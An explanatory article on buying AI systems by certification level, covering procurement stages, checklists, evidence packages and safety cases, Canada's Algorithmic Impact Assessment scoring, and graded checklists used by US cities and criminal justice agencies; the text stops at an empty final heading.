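# Buying AI systems by certification level: procurement checklists and evidence packages

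## Levels, checklists and evidence in a purchase

Procurement is how an organisation buys goods or services from an outside supplier, from first stating a need to the end of the contract. Public bodies buy under detailed legal rules because they spend public money and have to treat competing suppliers equally. The European Commission puts public procurement in the European Union at around EUR 2.5 trillion a year, or about 15% of GDP, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*. Private companies write their own rules, though most follow similar steps.

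An AI system is harder to buy well than most products because the buyer usually cannot see how it arrives at an output, and the seller may replace the underlying model during the contract. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) warns that an AI system's functions and consequences often become clear only during deployment.

Buyers have begun to ask sellers for proof of safety, and some ask for more proof as the stakes rise. They organise these demands in a procurement checklist, which sets out the conditions a buyer confirms before award, at acceptance and during the contract. The evidence package is the connected set of records that supports each claim on which the purchase depends. Some schemes add a certification level, a published grade for a system, a supplier or an audit. These grades measure different things in different schemes, and a buyer who mistakes a security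 grade for proof of safety can end up with a very secure system that does harm.

### The stages of a purchase

A benefits agency that wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions would start by setting out which questions the chatbot would handle, from whom, and why it would help. The UK government advised departments to begin at this stage an AI impact assessment, a written account of whom the system could affect and how. The agency cannot finish the assessment until it knows which product it will buy, so it revisits the assessment at "go/no go" decision points and after any substantial change to the design.

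The next step is the specification, which states what the product must do. The UK government preferred specifications that describe the problem and the required performance rather than the technology, so that suppliers could propose their own solutions. It also suggested asking where the training data came from and what the model's limits are, and left independent audits of the algorithms optional.

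At the selection stage, the agency judges the suppliers. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* covers this stage under current UK law, which lets buyers set "conditions of participation" on a supplier's legal and financial capacity and its technical ability. A supplier that fails any condition cannot receive the contract. The buyer may ask for evidence that a third party can verify, and if it names a particular qualification, it must accept equivalents. It may also let a supplier continue while still working towards a required standard, provided the supplier meets the condition before award.

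At the award stage, the buyer compares the tenders, the suppliers' offers. According to the UK government's *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts*, the winning tender must satisfy the buyer's requirements and be the best on the published award criteria. A high score at selection does not count towards the award.

The contract then turns the winning offer into duties, with remedies if the supplier breaks them. Before the chatbot goes live, agency staff run an acceptance test, checking it against the specification with pass marks they set in advance. The agency continues this testing, as monitoring, for as long as the system runs, because a model that loses accuracy can produce wrong decisions about citizens. When the contract ends, the agency recovers or deletes its data and moves to another supplier or back to manual work. This is much easier if the contract already defines what each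 side must do at that stage, as the UK government advised.

The effect of a checklist item depends on where in this sequence the buyer places it. Take, for example, the item "an independent laboratory has tested the chatbot's answers on eligibility". As a condition of entry, it excludes every bidder without such a test. (A UK buyer would write it into the specification, because conditions of participation may concern only the supplier.) As a contract duty, it requires the winner to commission the test after signature, perhaps every year, and the buyer has to rely on its remedies if the test never happens.

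As a scored criterion, the same item only earns points, and a bidder can make up for lost points elsewhere. Suppose price carries 70 points out of 100 and quality 30, with 10 of the quality points for safety evidence. A bidder with no safety evidence loses those 10 points but can recover them with a lower price, so a buyer who regards a safeguard as indispensable should not score it. The 30% share for quality is realistic because it is the normal minimum in the Commission's proposal for a new procurement regulation, as Mondaq's *The EU’s Proposed Public Procurement Act* explains.

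Under Article 44 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a public buyer may require a test report or certificate from an accredited conformity assessment body, an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies. The document can prove that a tender meets the technical specification, an award criterion or a contract condition. The buyer must also accept certificates from equivalent bodies. If a supplier could not obtain a certificate in time through no fault of its own, the buyer must accept other appropriate proof, such as the manufacturer's technical dossier, provided it shows that the requirement is met.

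The Commission proposed replacing this directive on 9 September 2026, and the EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027. Under the proposal, bidders would submit their credentials once and reuse them across tenders. This would save suppliers work, but each buyer would still need to check that a reused test report covers the version on offer.

### A checklist without levels

The *AI procurement checklist* from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) is a one-page list for companies that buy AI. Thirteen tick-boxes follow the words "ensure you understand" and cover the supplier's reputation and legal compliance, the fit with the buyer's needs and principles, the training data, security risks and incident plans, data storage, accuracy and bias results, ownership of outputs, terms of service, cost, lock-in, integration and support. Four more boxes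 list what the buyer should offer to share with the supplier, including the expected use of the system and any faults or incidents.

The list has no levels and no pass mark. A sole trader buying a transcription tool and a bank buying a credit-scoring model have the same thirteen boxes to tick, and either could read and understand poor accuracy results and still tick the box. This design is reasonable for the intended readers, because the list is part of MBIE's *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* (2025), which is voluntary and leaves each business to decide how far each part matters in its own context. The guidance also suggests some ways to find answers, such as a trial isolated from the company's other systems, a model card (the developer's summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and possible biases), or a third-party assessment.

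Still, a buyer could not reject a supplier based on this list alone. To make the accuracy and bias checkbox a condition, the buyer would have to add a threshold, say what record would show that the system meets it, and name the person who will read that record.

### Evidence packages and safety cases

These additions make up an evidence package. Each entry links a claim to a piece of evidence, and the evidence to a reviewer. For the benefits chatbot, one claim might be that at least 98% of answers on eligibility are correct. The evidence would be a test report that gives the model version, date, questions and marking method. The reviewers might be a benefits officer, who checks a sample of the marking, and an engineer, who confirms that the tested version is the one delivered.

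The link can fail at any point. A supplier may hand over two hundred pages of policies that support no particular claim. A test report may be sound but concern last year's model, or the right report may arrive and nobody at the agency may have the time or skill to read it. (The full contents of a package come later, in the purchase worked through at three levels.)

The most developed form of the link is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear power, rail and offshore oil have long written safety cases for their regulators. The writer breaks a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one. The writer also explains why the smaller claims together establish the top one, and lists the argument's assumptions.

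Suppose the agency now wants the chatbot to refuse applications as well as answer questions. The top claim in the safety case might be that no eligible person loses money because of a wrong refusal. The supporting claims would be that the chatbot seldom errs, that an officer reviews every refusal, and that an appeal reaches a decision before the next payment is due. The agency could tick "human review in place" on a checklist as soon as it had a review procedure, but in a safety case the seller has to show that the review catches errors. If the logs record officers approving nearly every refusal within ten seconds, the seller can support neither the claim about review nor the top claim.

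The seller usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so the reviewer has to look for missing hazards as well as weak evidence. A safety case also takes a lot of work to write and read, and few buyers would want one for a transcription tool.

### Proportionate requirements

The question of how much evidence a purchase needs predates the current schemes. In June 2020 the UK government and the World Economic Forum published closely related guidance on it. Project fellows from Deloitte, Salesforce and the UK government's Office for AI contributed to the Forum's toolkit. The toolkit's central idea was that buyers should first assess risk, then apply the guidelines in proportion to that risk.

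The workbook in the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) contains a tool with eight yes-or-no questions, whose answers point the buyer to requirements for the tender. A buyer who needs to understand how the system processes data adds five requirements, and so does a buyer who lacks the skills to assess its performance. A buyer in an area of public interest, such as health or social assistance, only gives more weight to a requirement that already applies. The Forum cautioned that other requirements may be essential too. Even so, the tool addresses gaps in the buyer's knowledge more firmly than the stakes for the public, because a bidder can offset a poor score on the weighted requirement with a low price.

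"Proportionate" also had more than one meaning. The Forum mostly used it to mean more checks where more harm is possible. In its 2020 guidelines, the UK government used it to warn against burdens that would deter small suppliers. Under the Procurement Act 2023, conditions of participation must be proportionate to the nature, complexity and cost of the contract. Cost is a poor guide to harm because even a cheap chatbot can refuse thousands of applications.

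Neither publication gave buyers a graded set of evidence to demand, though the Forum reprinted Canada's four impact levels as a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) found that UK guidance still didn't explain clearly or comprehensively how to buy AI in the public interest, and that local government had to work out what this meant in practice. The UK government published a broader AI Playbook in February 2025 and planned to update its section on buying AI in April 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*.

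### Impact, control and assurance

A graded scheme must define what its levels represent. An impact level indicates how much harm a particular use of an AI system could do. A control level sets how many safeguards a supplier or system must have and how strict they must be. An assurance level indicates how deeply someone has examined the claims, and so how much confidence the findings deserve.

The benefits chatbot shows why control, impact and assurance levels need to be kept separate. Suppose it runs on a highly secured cloud service, the agency uses it to refuse benefits, and only its seller has examined it. Its control level is high, at least for security, because encryption, restricted access and logging protect claimants' data. Its impact level is also high, because a wrong refusal can leave a household without income. The World Economic Forum's guidelines treat chatbots that mainly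 provide information as lower risk, but call for particular scrutiny of systems that drive decisions in social services. The chatbot's assurance level is low, because nobody outside the seller has checked whether the refusals are correct.

Combining these ratings into one grade from 1 to 4 would hide differences between systems. The chatbot, with impact at 4, control at 4 and assurance at 1, averages 3. A system rated 3 on every count also averages 3, although outsiders have examined that system but not the chatbot. Using the lowest rating gives the chatbot a 1, but a tool that only gives office opening hours, with impact at 1 and the other two at 4, would also get a 1. Using the highest rating gives both the chatbot and the opening-hours tool a 4.

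A better formula would not fix this, because the grades measure different things. A high impact level means that the buyer needs more protection, while high control and assurance levels mean that the buyer has more. Impact also depends on how the buyer chooses to use the system, so the seller cannot carry an impact level from one customer to the next. The agency raised the chatbot's impact level without changing the software when it moved the chatbot from answering questions to refusing claims.

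The grades can be combined if the impact level sets minimums for the other two. For example, a rule might require at least level 3 in both control and assurance for impact level 4. The chatbot would meet the control minimum but not the assurance one, so the agency would know to ask for more assurance. A single label such as "approved for level 4 uses" is then acceptable shorthand, as long as the buyer can look up the separate grades.

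Assurance also has to apply to a particular claim. An outside body may have examined the cloud service thoroughly, which can give the agency high confidence in the hosting but almost none in the chatbot's answers. The risk is that when the buyer asks whether the chatbot is safe, a salesperson presents the hosting certificate in good faith.

### Who examines, and who could be wrong

Assurance depends partly on who does the examination. In each of the four common arrangements, a different party does this work and can make the decisive mistake.

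| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation: a formal statement that a condition is met | The seller | The seller, through error or self-interest, with no outside check to catch it |
| Buyer testing | The buyer's staff, or testers they hire | The buyer, if its test cases differ from real ones or it lacks skill or access |
| Certification: a certificate of conformity with a published standard | A certification body, usually at the seller's expense | The certifier on the facts; the standard's authors, if they left out the relevant risk |
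| Third-party audit: an examination of claims by a body independent of seller and buyer | The auditor, with documents and access from the seller | The auditor, if the seller withholds something or the scope is too narrow |

Certification and audit overlap, since a certifier often relies on an audit before issuing a certificate. They differ mostly in the result. A certificate records a pass or a grade against an existing standard, while an audit can end in a report with findings and reservations, which is more informative but takes more skill to use. "Conformity assessment" is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal or standard requirements. In some schemes the maker carries it out alone, so a buyer who reads the phrase in a tender should ask who did the assessment.

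Attestation is cheap, which matters because a small supplier may be unable to pay for an audit before it has won a contract. The Welsh Government notes that site visits, samples and audits suit some purchases and not others. For the opening-hours tool, a signed statement is probably enough, and the buyer can enforce it if the contract makes it binding. For refusals of benefits, a signed statement is weak evidence, because mistakes harm the claimants and only the seller has checked the system.

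An independent examination can still be shallow. An auditor with two days and a folder of documents may learn less about the chatbot than agency staff who spend a month testing it on old cases whose right answers they already know. An assurance level therefore has to record what the examiner could see and do as well as who the examiner was. Researchers have attempted such a scale by proposing four audit levels for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

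## Canada: requirements set by the impact of a decision

Since 2019, Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has tied the safeguards around a federal automated system to the harm its decisions could do. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. In *Directive du gouvernement du Canada sur la prise de décision automatisée*, Fekete and Ip (2019) explained to suppliers that it sets minimum requirements for federal departments. It therefore applies to suppliers only through their contracts with those departments.

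The directive applies when a system makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official to make one. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that include assessing benefit applications, judging eligibility for entry to Canada and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Because the directive covers partial automation, a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign off the system's result. The directive would probably not cover the benefits chatbot while it only answered general questions, but probably would once it began to refuse claims.

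### From answers to a level

The department determines the impact level by filling in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures to manage the risk). The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, of which 55 are for data, 52 for the decision's effects, and 62 for the project, system, algorithm and type of decision combined.

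The points for risk add up to the raw impact score. Answers about mitigation earn up to 77 separate points in areas such as consultation, data quality, audit trails, privacy protection and a way for clients to challenge a decision. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

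Suppose a department scores the claim-refusing chatbot at 90 raw points, which is 53% of the maximum of 169 and puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, or 80.5% of the mitigation maximum, the tool deducts 13.5 points from the raw score. The remaining 76.5 points are 45% of the raw maximum, so the chatbot drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, it would stay at Level III.

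The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is near the boundary with the level below. A Level III system falls to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59% of the maximum, and a Level IV system falls to Level III only if its raw score is below about 88%.

The deduction gives a department a reason to plan safeguards at the design stage, but it also mixes a grade for controls into the impact level. A privacy assessment and a good audit trail do not make a wrong refusal any less harmful. Departments also get some of the credit for measures they must take at every level, such as offering clients a way to challenge decisions. The published results list the raw, mitigation and current scores separately, so a reader can undo the deduction.

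The raw score includes points for more than the type of decision and its effects. A system with every available point in those two areas and half the points everywhere else would score 68% and reach only Level III. But the 2023 text of the directive defined the levels only by the decision's effects, from brief and reversible at Level I to irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed definitions that also mention the context and the data, which is closer to how the questionnaire is scored.

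### What each level adds

At every level, the department has to consult its lawyers, test the data and the model for bias before launch, monitor results afterwards and tell clients how to challenge a decision. The table lists the duties that increased with the level in the 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, with a published review or summary | As Level II | At least two experts, with a published review or summary |
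| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Also published documentation on how the system works, its training data and any audits | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
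| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Also completed courses | Also recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

The requirements increase most between Level II and Level III, where the system can no longer make decisions alone and the department's top official has to approve the system. In the worked example, one mitigation point therefore determines whether a human has to make the final decision on each claim.

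The 2024 proposals would have narrowed that step. Levels I and II would both require a notice to clients, training, and approval by the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. A system at either level could still make decisions alone, but staff would have to take part in quality assurance and be able to override it. The proposals also removed the option of publishing a system's specifications in an academic journal instead of having a peer review.

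The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments made systems more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The final text differs from the proposals. For example, the current questionnaire's instructions cite several duties under different subsection numbers, so a bidder should take the duties for its tender from the text in force.

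The 2023 text did not prohibit purchases at any level. A department could operate even a system with irreversible effects if the Treasury Board approved it. In its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked whether the government should ban some uses, and whether bans should be based on human rights, a risk threshold or the type of technology.

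### When the department buys the system

A department can usually answer the questionnaire from its own records if it built the system, but if it bought the system, it depends on the seller for much of the information, including how the algorithm reaches its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use, and where its data came from.

If the department does not know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. The department therefore gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but a missing answer to a risk question can lower the risk score. Suppose 6 of the chatbot's 90 raw points came from questions about the algorithm, and the seller refused to answer them. The raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the chatbot would be rated Level II without any credit for mitigation. A buyer can prevent this by making complete answers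 a condition of the tender and asking for the records behind them, since the department may have to produce documentary evidence on request.

The department completes the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the supplier built. It may well sign the contract between the two assessments. If the second assessment raises the system from Level II to Level III, the department needs more documentation, more training and a design in which a human makes the final decision. Unless the contract already obliges the supplier to support those duties, the department will have to negotiate for that support after it has lost most of its bargaining power.

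The directive also sets out what departments should secure in a licence for proprietary software. Under the 2023 text, the supplier had to deliver every released version of the components to the department for safekeeping. The government also kept the right to access and test the system, and to bring in outside auditors, when a specific audit, investigation or court case required it. The 2024 proposals kept these rights and extended the duty to obtain every version to all software components. The current instructions still include a check on whether trade secrets or licence terms could restrict a department's access.

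These rights help in a dispute because an auditor can test the version that made the decision. They are less useful for everyday purchasing, because a right that depends on a specific audit or investigation does not clearly cover an acceptance test or a monthly check. The department should write those into the contract separately. The delivery requirement also suits installed software better than a large model that the seller runs on its own servers and may be unwilling to hand over.

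Canada also has a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers. The 2023 directive did not mention the list, and its duties were the same whether or not a supplier was on it. A listed supplier's system therefore still needs its own assessment.

An impact level has no fixed expiry date, but the department must review the assessment on a schedule and update it when the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many people or operate in fast-changing settings. The seller may be the only one who knows that a model has changed, so the department needs a contract clause requiring notice of every new version.

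If the system fails, the directive gives the department no claim against the seller, so repairs, refunds and termination depend on the contract. The 2023 text provided for consequences only within government, under the Financial Administration Act, and the 2024 proposals dropped that section.

### Departments as their own scorers

The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, and a low score saves it work. A Level I system needs no peer review, and at Level II no human has to make the final decision. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, published in August 2024, groups Canada's questionnaire with tools from the government of Dubai and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, because all of them rely on self-assessment. An official can produce a low score honestly, since many of the answers involve judgement and someone who has spent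 a year on a project may believe that its errors will be easy to reverse.

The government's main safeguard is publication. Departments post their final results on the Open Government Portal, and the results can show the points for individual answers. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada assessed a prototype assistant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows that the answer "Design" to the question about the project's phase added no points, and it rates the system at Level II.

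The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning system for managing Employment Insurance work at Level I. Its raw score was 30 and its mitigation score 29, and it received no deduction. The department argued that officers recalculate a claim whenever a client asks about their file. Recalculation may well justify the low score, but it protects only people who know enough to ask. At Level I, the department did not have to notify clients about the system, though the 2024 proposals would have required it to.

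Neither result shows that departments score themselves too low. To find that out, someone independent would have to score the same systems again and compare the answers. Comparing published scores over time would not settle this, because the questionnaire keeps changing. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The dates on the Open Government Portal do not help much either. A record for a Canada Border Services Agency reporting programme, released in November 2024, has a modification date of February 2026, but readers cannot tell from that date alone whether the agency reconsidered its answers or only corrected the page.

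The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments did not have to release their peer reviews and that it was unclear when they had to release their assessments. The directive's 2023 text required departments to release both before a system goes into production. Consultation participants also thought that the government handled periodic reviews inconsistently. In response, the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* promised to require periodic reviews of published assessments and to check compliance with the transparency rules through the government's existing framework for judging how well departments are managed. Such a check can show whether a department published its assessment, but not whether the answers in it were right.

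The Secretariat later wrote a guide to make the answers better and more consistent, and in 2025 it added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. Under its 2024 proposals, peer reviewers would have examined the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. A senior official would have had to approve the assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive.

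Peer review is the strongest of these checks, although the department chooses the reviewer and may pay a contractor to do the work. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only projects at Levels II, III and IV must undergo review, so no reviewer has to look at a system that the department wrongly scores at Level I. Outside experts could find such errors by rescoring a random sample of Level I assessments, but the 2024 proposals did not include this check.

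## Cities and criminal justice agencies: graded checklists and how they are used

Canada's federal departments must follow the directive, but local governments and criminal justice agencies in the United States often choose their own checklists. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) offers police, courts, prisons and community organisations a graded checklist. The Council is a nonpartisan think tank, and the task force that wrote the framework included police executives, technology developers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The framework is voluntary, and agencies may adapt it.

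### How an agency sets the level

The agency first asks six yes-or-no questions to screen the system for prohibited uses. One is whether the system decides on detention or sentencing without the possibility of substantial human review. Another is whether it impairs a person's right to contest a decision. If any answer is yes, the agency stops the purchase unless it can document that it has removed the feature or fully mitigated the risk.

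The agency then uses eight more questions to rate the risk as low or substantial. A system is probably substantial-risk if even one answer is yes, such as when it influences decisions like arrest, bail or parole, monitors individuals, processes sensitive personal data, or affects access to services. The task force deliberately set a low threshold, suggesting that substantial risk could begin at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

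This design suits staff without technical training. Anyone in a sheriff's office can say whether a tool influences arrests, and a yes normally determines the rating. Only a low rating requires answering all eight questions, including whether the system could do unjustified harm to one group more than others, which may require a statistician. But the scale is coarse. Software that transcribes police interviews handles sensitive personal data, so it would probably get the same rating as software that recommends sentences.

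The task force also tells agencies to compare the system with current practice, since a tool could make a high-stakes decision less risky than it is today. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether to buy, but sellers could also use it to argue for a lower risk level, for example by claiming that a bail tool is low-risk because judges are more biased than its software. An agency would do better to count such an improvement only in the framework's separate opportunity rating, which depends on performance, the quality of the evidence, support from users and the community, and cost.

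A system with substantial risk and low opportunity faces a strong presumption against purchase. If the opportunity is also substantial, the agency may proceed with every safeguard in place. Low-risk systems need only the basic safeguards, but the agency should do a cost-benefit analysis first if the opportunity is low.

The agency's own team rates each system's risk. Every team includes an operational leader, a legal expert and end-users, and community representatives and a sector specialist join for substantial-risk systems. But the team forms several steps before it determines the risk, so if the basic team wrongly rates a system as low-risk, the people most likely to object may never see it. Similarly, no peer reviewer sees a Canadian system wrongly scored at Level I. For substantial-risk systems, the head of the agency or someone of equal authority should approve the team's memo before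 procurement begins.

### What each level adds

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* uses the rating to set contract terms. Level 1 terms apply to every system, and substantial-risk systems are also subject to Level 2 terms.

| Subject | Level 1: every system | Level 2: added for substantial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test documentation, known limitations, bias tests where relevant, references from other justice agencies | Independent validation of performance claims; a pilot with success criteria |
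| Transparency | Plain-language explanations; access for auditors and oversight staff | Transparency of the algorithm, with protection for intellectual property; audit rights for independent experts |
| Rights | Staff can override the system; seller certifies compliance with nondiscrimination law | Legal review of due process and equal protection; terms that preserve people's right to challenge decisions |
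| Data | Agency owns the data; no training on it without written consent | None |
| Changes | Notice of any change, new validation after updates, right to refuse updates that change the risk | None |
| Failure | Seller accepts liability for errors and covers the agency for civil rights violations; agency may terminate | None |
| Community | None | Seller attends community meetings and addresses concerns |

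Level 1 already includes most of the terms. Level 2 mainly adds outside scrutiny, so a higher impact level raises the required assurance more than the required controls. At Level 2, the agency should also run a pilot of at least six months, analyse alternatives that don't use AI, and set up a community advisory committee. Experts with no ties to the seller or the agency should test the system on representative data and publish the results, with suitable confidentiality. The guide sets no minimum accuracy, so each agency has to set its own.

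The task force's wider framework recommends independent technical validation for any highly complex system, even a low-risk one, but the contract list includes a term on independent validation only at Level 2. A tool built on a large language model would usually count as complex because it takes free text and can answer the same question differently each time. An agency buying a low-risk chatbot should therefore add that term to its contract, or the seller may have no duty to help the testers.

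An approval lasts until the next assessment, which is due every year for substantial-risk systems and before contract renewal for the rest. A new use, a major update, a performance problem or a change in the law should trigger a fresh assessment straight away.

If the system fails, the agency can terminate the contract and claim under the liability terms, provided the seller agreed to them. If the seller refuses, the Council on Criminal Justice advises the agency to look for other sellers or reconsider using AI at all. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or end them. The liability terms are likely to be hard to agree on because they are the same at both levels. A small company selling a courtroom scheduling tool would have to accept the same liability as a company selling software that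 influences bail.

### Checklists without levels

The GovAI Coalition is a group of US state and local governments. It began because sellers were hesitant to answer questions from San José staff about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, and the Coalition published its first templates in March 2024.

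The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form on which sellers describe the training data and whether it was legally obtained, the test data, current performance, known biases and the conditions in which the system works poorly. Sellers also say whether customers can stay on the current version when a new one appears, and whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias. Like New Zealand's list, the form has no levels or pass mark, and the sellers' answers are attestation at most.

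The Coalition's vendor agreement turns some of these topics into duties for sellers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a legal addendum that requires sellers to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. The paper is based on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the cities planned to pick the items that mattered most to them from the Coalition's templates, so cities that use the same agreement may hold sellers to different duties.

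The *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* (IEEE 3119), from the international engineers' association IEEE, describes a process for government buyers. The process runs from defining the problem through solicitation, evaluation and contract negotiation to monitoring, and at each stage the buyer identifies, ranks and reduces risks. IEEE describes these practices as tailored to the purchase, but its summary mentions no fixed levels. Following the standard would show that a city bought carefully, but not that the product is safe. The full text, IEEE (2025), is 177 pages long and costs about EUR 167, while the Council's and the Coalition's documents are free.

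Of these documents, only the Council's sets out graded requirements. A city that uses one of the others has to add its own levels, and some cities in the interviews did so by requiring usage rules, public reports and regular monitoring for high-risk systems. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states combine the two approaches by making reviews depend on risk and requiring every seller to provide a fact sheet to win or renew a contract.

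### What sellers write, and who can read it

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed federal purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), but the evidence on local buyers comes mostly from small interview studies. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examine the paperwork most closely in *Disclosure or Marketing*. They collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from sellers and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

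Sellers were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. One seller claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot compare with anything. Another reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%, which is useful for a budget but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

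The interviews help explain these gaps. The Coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable registry, so many sellers treated the form as an advertisement. They also worried that competitors would learn about their methods from the registry or through public records requests. Some sellers build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it.

The study may understate what buyers could get. Sellers submitted these sheets to the Coalition without necessarily competing for a particular contract, and they might write more in a tender where the buyer rejects blank answers. A buyer could also ask for test results in a confidential annex, where public records law allows it.

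Even when a seller answers in full, the buyer needs someone who can judge the answer. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked sellers for performance figures but did not know which figures were good enough. Her city had no threshold, and the templates leave each city to set its own.

In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in governments with more experience. They interviewed officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore about Canada's directive and the World Economic Forum's guidelines, but do not say how many. They also had a Harvard research group look for ways to satisfy the wording of the Forum's guidelines while defeating their purpose. Most of the tricks relied on reading the guidelines narrowly. For example, a seller could avoid a transparency requirement by claiming that its model was too complex to explain,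 and a buyer without AI expertise might not know that a simpler model could work as well.

One of their examples shows how a correct answer can mislead a buyer. A tool predicts whether defendants will reoffend and is wrong about 200 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of every 1,000 white defendants, so the seller can truthfully report 80% accuracy for both groups. But if the errors overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants, the tool discriminates. A buyer who checks only that accuracy is equal will miss this, but can catch it by asking for the two types of error separately for each group.

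Adding questions alone would not solve this problem. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) examined two public-sector checklists, including the Forum's, and found them fairly comprehensive. The main technical gap was in how people would work with the system once it was in place.

### AI that arrives outside a tender

Checklists attached to tenders miss many purchases. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most AI tools without a tender, although they based this on interviews and did not count purchases.

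The simplest route is a small purchase. City staff can often buy tools below a price limit with a government card, without a tender or a negotiated contract. In one city, the IT department struggled to find out about such tools before staff bought them. Pilot projects can easily fall below the limit too. Zick and colleagues describe a city that used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. Because the study covered only one square, it cost too little to need the full procurement process.

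A city can close this gap by basing the decision to review a tool on how it will be used rather than on its price. One city in the interviews sent anything involving an outside company through a central review, and another built its AI review into the online system that staff already used for purchases. The review can be short, since the Council's screening and risk questions would take an experienced official a few minutes for a simple tool. But staff who buy with a card usually accept the seller's standard terms, so the city can use the checklist only to decide whether they may use the tool and what data they may put into it.

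Free tools and trials can bypass the purchasing department. One city employee used a free transcription service that could have exposed residents' information and confidential government business. Gifts can be much larger, as when Palantir, a data analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. A city can require the same review for gifts and trials as for purchases, set an end date for each trial, and fully assess the tool before extending the trial. For chatbots that staff already use informally, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a separate policy on permitted tasks, data that staff may not enter, and review of the output.

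Sellers have also added AI features to software that cities already use, under existing contracts, and some refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others could not switch off AI features in software they depended on. The Council treats an AI feature added to a non-AI product as a new deployment, and its Level 1 terms give the agency notice of changes and a right to refuse updates that change the risk. These terms help only if they are in the contract before the seller adds the feature. For older contracts, the best chance to add them is at renewal, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that some contracts last a decade or more.

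Buyers sometimes do not realise that a new product contains AI. An official told Zick and colleagues about a welfare case management system that used AI to choose the order of the cases. The agency had not planned to buy AI, so the AI checks never applied. To catch this, buyers could ask in every software tender whether any part of the product ranks, predicts, recommends or generates content.

Finally, a city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, usually without renegotiating it. Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* helps agencies find contracts to share. Sharing contracts could spread good terms as easily as bad ones. The risk rating does not transfer with the contract, so the second city should rate its own use before checking whether the contract has the terms for that level.

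### Form-filling or help for non-experts

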